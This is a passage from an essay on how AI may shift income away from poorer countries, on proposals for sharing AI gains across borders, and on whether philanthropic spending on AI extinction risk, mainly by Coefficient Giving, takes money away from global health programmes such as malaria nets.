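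UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, is more concerned about ownership. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* found that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounted for 40% of the world's corporate spending on research and development.

AI could slow poorer countries' catch-up with richer ones even if it makes all of them richer. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for this decade, AI raises potential growth in advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6% a year, and in developing ones from 4.1% to 4.9%. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If those rates held, the time it takes their output to double relative to that of advanced economies would rise from about 25 years to about 55.

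An egalitarian would regret that poorer countries catch up more slowly in this case, but a prioritarian would still prefer it to having no AI, because those countries grow faster than they otherwise would. In Korinek and Stiglitz's example, by contrast, the poor country ends up worse off than it began, so both would object.

### Sharing the gains across borders

One way poorer countries could be compensated is through a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. It is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Suppose a company promises 20% of any profit above 1% of world output, which is now about $1.2 trillion. If it made a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion, or about $1,200 for each of the 130 million jobs at risk in poorer countries. Companies might agree because the promise costs them nothing unless their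 profits are larger than any company has ever made.

But for the same reason, poorer countries can't rely on it. AI could displace millions of people without making any developer that profitable. In the call-centre example, the AI company gets one-fifth of the money and the bank keeps the rest. If developers compete on price, most of the gain goes to their customers, who have made no such promise.

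| Scheme | Who would pay | Who would have to agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies with enormous profits | Their boards and shareholders | May never pay out |
| Global compensation fund | Taxpayers in countries that gain | Those countries' legislatures, year after year | Voters may want to help displaced workers at home first |
| Tax on computing power | Data-centre operators and their customers | Governments that host data centres, above all the United States and China | Operators can move, and useful tools cost more too |
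| Sharing out multinationals' taxable profits by formula | Large multinational companies | Most large economies | The choice of formula decides who benefits |

Korinek and Stiglitz favour the last of these, along with a global minimum tax on companies. At present a multinational can often book its profits where taxes are low. Under a formula, each country would instead tax a share of the company's worldwide profits. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a formula based only on sales could disadvantage poorer countries, since rich customers buy more. Such a formula would also not help the Philippines in the call-centre example, because the AI company's customer is in America. A formula that compensated countries for lost work would have to count something else, such as population.

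A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, because most computing happens in a few large data centres. It might also reduce extinction risk slightly by making the largest training runs more expensive. But the United States, which has most of the computing power in the largest clusters, would have to tax its own companies and send much of the money abroad.

The main obstacle to nearly all of these schemes is getting the United States to agree. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals, but the United States later obtained an exemption for American groups from the main rules. Poorer countries have little to offer in exchange for American agreement. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that rich countries should act out of self-interest, since people in poorer countries may turn against globalisation if they come to see it as a way of extracting money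 from them. They also challenge supporters of a universal basic income to pay it to everyone in the world.

### Catastrophe or a different kind of wrong

Mass job losses could be a different kind of catastrophe from extinction. If a country that relies on textile exports could no longer pay for imported food, many people might die. More often, displaced workers would lose income, security and standing. They could recover if they found other work or received enough support, whereas nobody can recover from extinction.

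Unlike extinction, job losses could be compensated, and this affects what makes them wrong. In Korinek and Stiglitz's example, the invention makes the world richer, and the winners could repay the losers in full. The injustice is that the winners keep all the gains. If the world automated call centres and shared the proceeds, it might meet Hansson's condition that a system of risks should work to everyone's advantage.

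Job losses shouldn't have to cause as many expected deaths as extinction risk to deserve a response. A 1% chance of extinction means more expected deaths than almost any plausible amount of unemployment, but a government that lets its companies profit from other people's losses still owes those people something. It can pay them and also reduce extinction risk, because payment takes tax revenue and political agreement, while reducing the risk mostly takes research and limits on developers.

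The two dangers could converge if human labour lost its value everywhere. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that industrial workers gained political power as well as higher wages because employers needed them, and that AI could reverse both gains. A government that no longer needed its people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them. If this became permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even if nobody died, and people in countries that own no AI would have the least power to resist it.

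## Where the money goes and what it shows

In her question about malaria nets, Srinivasan assumes that money spent on preventing extinction would otherwise have gone to the poor. Some critics add that how donors divide their money shows whose lives they value. The accounts can't establish either claim, because they don't show what donors would have done instead or why they gave as they did. But they do rule out some versions of the complaint.

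### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), it committed $352 million to AI safety research, security and field building in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

GiveWell looks for the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries. It expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion this year, up from $418 million (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

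Estimates of total health aid are less settled. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre, first put the 2025 total at $38.4 billion, according to Euronews (2025). Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2025) reported this as a 21% fall from 2024. IHME has since revised the fall to 12% and estimates a further 5% fall in 2026, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026). The totals in the table are based on IHME's original figure for 2024, which it may also have revised.

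The figures for governments' direct health aid come from the OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026), and the HIV figures come from KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion in 2025* (2026). The last two rows give rounder figures, one from G-FINDER, a yearly survey of research funding, and the other from the accounts and spending plans of four technology companies.

| Spending | 2024 or earlier | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
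|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion, expected | Coefficient Giving |
| GiveWell's grants | | $418 million | about $1 billion, expected | GiveWell |
| Gates Foundation, global health | | about $6.2 billion | about $6.5 billion | Calculated from Think Global Health |
| Governments' direct health aid | $17.6 billion | | $9.5 to $12.5 billion, projected | OECD |
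| Donor governments' HIV funding | $8.3 billion | $6.2 billion | | KFF |
| Health aid from all sources | about $49 billion | about $43 billion | about $41 billion | Calculated from IHME's estimates |
| Research on neglected diseases | about $4 billion (2023) | | | G-FINDER |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, largely on AI | | about $400 billion | over $600 billion, planned | Company accounts and plans |

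The rows overlap, since total health aid includes the Gates Foundation's spending and most of the HIV money. The first row also understates spending on AI risk, because it leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety research. Longview, another philanthropic funder, directed more than $50 million in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, though some of that was for work on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks.

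In 2025 the Gates Foundation alone gave about 18 times as much to global health as Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety. In 2026 the ratio will be about six to one. The four technology companies spent more than a thousand times as much in 2025 as Coefficient Giving's AI safety programme. This table is good evidence for the view that the world puts too much money into AI and too little into the poor, but very little of the money going into AI is for preventing extinction.

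### How the largest funder divides its money

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how the funder keeps separate budgets for four "worldviews". One aims at measurable gains in health and income, often for the world's poorest people. Another aims to prevent global catastrophes, and the remaining two cover scientific progress and animal welfare.

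Coefficient Giving keeps separate pots because no neutral scale exists for comparing them. Someone who gives animals even a little moral weight may rank work against factory farming far above health programmes, while someone who gives them none will think that work worthless, and more data won't settle the disagreement. Coefficient Giving therefore sizes each pot by how credible it finds the worldview behind it, and accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard. It also splits the money because each pot has a limited number of excellent projects, so putting everything into one would mean funding mediocre projects there and missing good ones elsewhere.

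Within global health, projects compete on one scale. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving announced that it was lowering its funding bar from about 2,000 to about 1,000. At the new bar, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, that means buying a year of healthy life for $100.

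This rule reflects the funder's moral weights. If $100 buys a healthy year, and each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone with an income of $50,000, then a healthy year counts for as much as giving $100,000 to people with that income. The rule values a healthy year equally in Malawi and California, so it avoids the bias of methods that value lives by what people can pay for safety.

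Under the weights, money is also worth more when it goes to poorer people. If a dollar's value falls in proportion to income, a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone on $500 a year as for someone on $50,000. To meet the bar, a health project must do about ten times as much good as giving cash to very poor people. Saving a child who then lives 60 healthy years meets it if the cost is no more than $6,000, which is close to the usual estimate of $5,000 for saving a life with malaria nets.

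GiveWell uses different units, in which a bar of 1,000 is roughly 4.5. It lowered its bar from 8 to 6 earlier this year. When two funders' bars differ, they can do more good by shifting some money to the one that is turning away better projects. Coefficient Giving cites this as its main reason for choosing GiveWell when it decided to spend more on health.

So the funder has a common bar for nets, vaccines and vitamin supplements, but none that compares nets with AI safety. Critics can fairly say that a choice about whose losses matter is hidden in the size of each cause's budget. For 2026 the split looks fairly even, with $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations and a little more for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever, made jointly with GiveWell, was $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the cause that Srinivasan thought donors would abandon.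 Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution.

### How AI safety became one of its priorities

The even split is recent, and the funder was sceptical at first. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, traced the change using documents and dozens of interviews with effective altruists and researchers on existential risk. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. He agreed with many of its views, but he knew little about AI, and few of the people he thought should know more about it endorsed the institute.

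Open Philanthropy reversed this decision in 2015. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter on AI had changed Karnofsky's view of who counted as an expert. He now thought no established field had the relevant expertise, so he no longer counted the silence of mainstream researchers against the cause. The organisation's "shallow investigation" consisted of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about the risk.

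That method had an obvious bias, because people who had looked at the question and found nothing to worry about were less likely to be in the sample. Still, Open Philanthropy bet seven years before ChatGPT that AI would soon matter a great deal, and the bet turned out well. That supports the forecast about AI's importance, but it doesn't show that the grants have made anyone safer.

Taillandier and colleagues also found resentment inside effective altruism. An Open Philanthropy researcher described "a little bit of a disconnect" between the leaders, who had moved towards existential risk, and everyone else. A fellow at Bostrom's Oxford institute explained that the movement began with global health, where it could rank charities by the cost of saving a life. Once people added astronomical numbers of future lives to the calculation, malaria nets and deworming looked weak. In that case at least,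 the critics are right that counting future people gave today's poor lower priority.

Funding for AI safety was small for years. Between 2016 and 2023, Open Philanthropy directed a little over $270 million to safety-focused AI research, less than it now commits in some months.

### The aid cuts and what they may cost

Governments have cut far more from aid to the poor than AI safety has ever received. According to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), official development aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest yearly fall on record, and the United States accounted for 70% of the fall. The OECD expects another 6.9% drop in 2026, to $152 billion. These figures imply that aid fell by about $50 billion in 2025. If Coefficient Giving had spent its whole 2025 AI safety budget on aid, it would have replaced 0.7% of the loss.

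Health aid is falling fastest. By 2026, direct government aid may be as much as 60% below its 2024 level for malaria and 57% below for tuberculosis. About 60% of Malawi's health spending comes from abroad, and the OECD projects that direct health aid to the country will halve. Many governments have tried to make up the difference. IHME found that 49 of 54 African countries had raised their own health spending, but total health spending per person in low-income countries still fell by about 3% a year between 2024 and 2026.

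*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a study in *The Lancet Global Health*, projects the effects that continued aid cuts would have by 2030.

| Scenario | Extra deaths | Range of uncertainty | Extra deaths under age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cuts, continuing the recent trend | 9.4 million | 6.2 to 12.6 million | 2.5 million |
| Severe cuts | 22.6 million | 16.3 to 29.3 million | 5.4 million |

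In the mild scenario, aid falls by 10.6% each year (ThePrint), the average of the last two years' cuts (Euronews, 2026). If those cuts began in 2025, aid would be at 80% of its 2024 level in 2026 and 64% in 2028. The OECD's figures imply 71% and 69%. Actual cuts have therefore come sooner than in the mild scenario but may level off earlier. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026), which supported the study, notes that the model assumed an initial fall of only 15.8% in 2025. ISGlobal, the Barcelona institute that led the study, says in its own brief that the mild scenario is closest to the current path.

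Both projections rest on an association between aid and death rates in 93 low- and middle-income countries from 2002 to 2021. Places and periods with more aid per person had lower death rates, including 39% lower child mortality and 70% fewer deaths from HIV/AIDS. Aid surely caused much of the difference, since it paid for HIV drugs that people would otherwise not have had. But donors may also favour governments that are already good at reducing deaths, and countries with such governments would have fewer deaths after an aid cut than projected.

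A rough check suggests that the mild figure of 9.4 million deaths is plausible. Cutting aid by 10.6% a year over the six years to 2030 would remove about $400 billion compared with keeping it at its 2024 level, or roughly $42,000 per life lost. Aid also pays for schools, roads and refugees, so it probably saves far fewer lives per dollar than malaria nets, which save a life for every $5,000 spent.

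The OECD's listed reasons for the cuts are tight budgets, geopolitical tension, defence and a wish to spend more at home, not concern about extinction. The share of health aid reaching the poorest countries was shrinking even before the cuts. Low-income countries received close to 70% of health aid in the early 2000s and now receive less than 40%, according to the Center for Global Development's *It's Time for Health Aid to Refocus on the Poorest Countries*. Some of that drop is good news, because countries such as India have since grown out of the low-income group.

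### The new AI fortunes

Philanthropy may soon grow much larger, with money from AI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its non-profit foundation would commit an initial $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which means protecting society against harms from AI. That is more than six times what Coefficient Giving had directed from 2014 until it changed its name in 2025. Whether the money helps the worst off depends on which health work it funds. A treatment for Alzheimer's disease would probably reach rich countries first, while a better drug for tuberculosis would mostly help poorer ones.

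Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, Fortune reported when the company filed to go public in October 2026. After its first day of trading, in November, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. At that price, the pledge is worth about $14 billion for every 1% of the company the founders own.

A promise to give away a percentage leaves the choice of causes open. One reason to expect money for both global health and AI safety is that Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the seven. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects substantial new money for health, but warns that the amount depends on the value of some very volatile assets, what share of that value goes to philanthropy soon, and what share of the giving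 goes to health.

The amount that reaches the poor varies widely with how much donors give away and what share of it goes to global health. Suppose $14 billion is available. If donors give away 30% of it in the next few years and send 20% of that to global health, the poor get $840 million. If they give away 10% and send 5% of that to global health, the poor get $70 million.

Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects other donors to follow and wants charities to be large enough to use their money. It calls the increase a "one-off surge", so the roughly even split of 2026 may not last.

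If this new money pays for malaria nets, poor people will benefit from the same companies that critics accuse of endangering them. That would partly meet Hansson's condition for a fair risk. But the founders can direct their gifts wherever they like, so this is much weaker than giving poor people a share they can claim.

### From spending to values

Total spending on a cause doesn't show how much donors value the people it helps, because it depends on how long the cause has existed, how many people it needs to reach and what things cost. Bed nets for a whole country, for example, cost more than a team of mathematicians. The table therefore doesn't show that donors value today's poor far more than preventing extinction, a conclusion the critics would rightly reject.

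Donors who follow effective altruism try to look instead at marginal funding, meaning what the next dollar would do. For example, Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for the last dollar as its health budget grew, from a healthy year for about $50 to one for about $100. Total health spending rose while the next dollar did less good, but neither change meant that anyone had started to care more or less about Congolese children.

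For the same reason, a donor can give only to AI safety without thinking it more important than global health. *The train to crazy town* argues that if most other people neglect the cause, such a donor may be correcting an imbalance in society's overall spending. Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 was about 0.001% of world output, so it could hardly distort society's overall spending by itself.

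A weak point in the argument is that neglect alone doesn't make a cause good. Taillandier and colleagues quote a donor who gave mostly to malaria charities because the large expected values in longtermist calculations are "kind of like magic numbers". A prioritarian could reasonably prefer bed nets, whose benefits are easier to measure and go to people who are badly off now. But that dispute is about evidence and moral weights, and a donor who wrongly chooses extinction risk over bed nets isn't necessarily indifferent to the poor.

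Expecting powerful AI can even speed up help for the poor. Coefficient Giving expects that advanced AI, if handled safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid later. Its health funding is therefore more useful if spent soon, and it gives this as a secondary reason for giving faster.

### What would show that AI safety takes money from the poor

In economics, one kind of spending crowds out another when it makes the other fall or grow less than it otherwise would. The moral argument depends heavily on the size of this effect. The table below is based on $1 billion of AI safety spending and varies the share that would otherwise have bought malaria nets at $5,000 per life saved. The last column applies the earlier formula, counting only the 8.2 billion people alive now and weighting them equally.

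| Share that would have bought nets | Lives the nets would have saved | Cut in extinction risk needed to match them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200,000 | 24 in a million |
| 20% | 40,000 | 5 in a million |
| 5% | 10,000 | 1.2 in a million |

The first row is close to what the critics assume, and 200,000 deaths would be a very serious harm. But that estimate is too high, because the best places for nets would run out and saving each additional life would cost more. If the donors would otherwise have kept the money or given it to a university, the poor lose almost nothing.

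Researchers can't determine which row is most accurate by comparing totals from year to year. Coefficient Giving greatly increased its spending on both causes in 2026, but its donors had also become richer, and the health budget might have grown more without AI safety. A better test would use an event that changed a donor's AI spending but not the donor's wealth. For example, if another funder took over a large AI grant, researchers could check whether the freed money went to health. They could also compare donors who took up AI safety with similar donors who didn't, to see whether their gifts to poverty charities diverged.

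The period before 2026 fits the critics' account better. Coefficient Giving's bar for health grants had risen from about 1,000 in 2022–23 to 2,000, so it was turning down projects it would once have funded. In 2023 it committed money to GiveWell's recommendations only up to 2025, and GiveWell didn't expect the support to continue after that. Its spending on technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. These facts are consistent with AI safety crowding out health but don't establish it, since a fall in the expected value of the donors' assets would also have raised the bar for health.

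The strongest evidence of crowding out is the chief executive's acknowledgement, in the letter, that Coefficient Giving still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Some crowding out within this one funder is therefore almost certain. It happens when the funder sets the budget for each fund, so no record will show an application for bed nets being rejected in favor of a particular AI grant. The effect on health aid as a whole must be small, because even the whole AI safety budget is small next to the government cuts.

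Spending is also a poor measure of what a cause takes from other causes. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now trains several groups of around 100 people a year, and its alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies and government institutes. The grant, which would have bought 50,000 bed nets, has therefore influenced whom governments consult about AI.

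Most of these people are programmers and mathematicians who would probably have worked for technology companies otherwise, so malaria research hasn't lost many of them. Economists, policy advisers and grant-makers can move between causes more easily. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its AI work, and it recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. If such people come from global health, the loss won't appear in grant data. A useful study would track people who once worked on poverty to find out how many left for AI and who replaced them.

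### Who gets to choose

The critics' procedural complaint is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether funding for AI extinction risk crowds out funding for other causes. A few donors in a few rich places decide which catastrophes deserve money, and the people affected can't contest the decision.

The way Coefficient Giving approves grants gives the complaint some force. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. Twelve days after a first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Moving this fast is sensible if the danger is close, but it leaves no time for anyone outside the organization to object.

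The people who make these choices are also a narrow group. According to Taillandier and colleagues, effective altruists are mostly young, white and male, live in the United States or Britain, and often attended the world's top universities. One of their interviewees, who works in laboratory-grown meat, complained of "people sitting in a room and deciding unilaterally" how to spend money in areas they don't know well.

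When so few people decide where the money goes, their mistakes also spread. In 2012 the charity Giving What We Can had to revise its estimate of how much good deworming did, because the underlying figures contained serious errors. The head of Fortify Health, a GiveWell-funded charity that adds iron to flour in India, raises the same worry in *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*. When one funder with one way of thinking supplies most of the money, a single flaw in its method affects everyone it funds, and small local organisations may lose staff to the large ones that can absorb big grants quickly.

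That example also shows that the complaint isn't really about extinction. Congolese parents had no vote on the $276 million for nets either.

Government aid only partly solves the problem of accountability, because the voters who can remove a government for cutting aid live in the donor country. Patients in Malawi had no more say in the American cuts than they have in a foundation's grants, and the cuts did them far more harm.

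The Global Fund, which pays for work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, divides its board's votes equally between donors and a group made up of recipient countries, charities and people affected by the diseases. A fund for AI safety could give seats to poorer countries in the same way. They might vote for less work on extinction and more on lost jobs, or for research on keeping AI safe in languages that developers neglect. Donors who believe that extinction threatens rich and poor equally would then have to persuade these countries of that.

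So far the funders have only partly answered their critics. Coefficient Giving says it wants global health to depend less on any single funder, itself included, because that would allow more independent judgement. It also invited proposals on how advanced AI will affect health and well-being, especially for people in low- and middle-income countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) lists a budget of $10 million to $30 million, which is at most about 3% of what the funder expects to spend on AI safety this year. The programme addresses many of the harms that critics say donors ignore, but Coefficient Giving still decides which proposals to fund.
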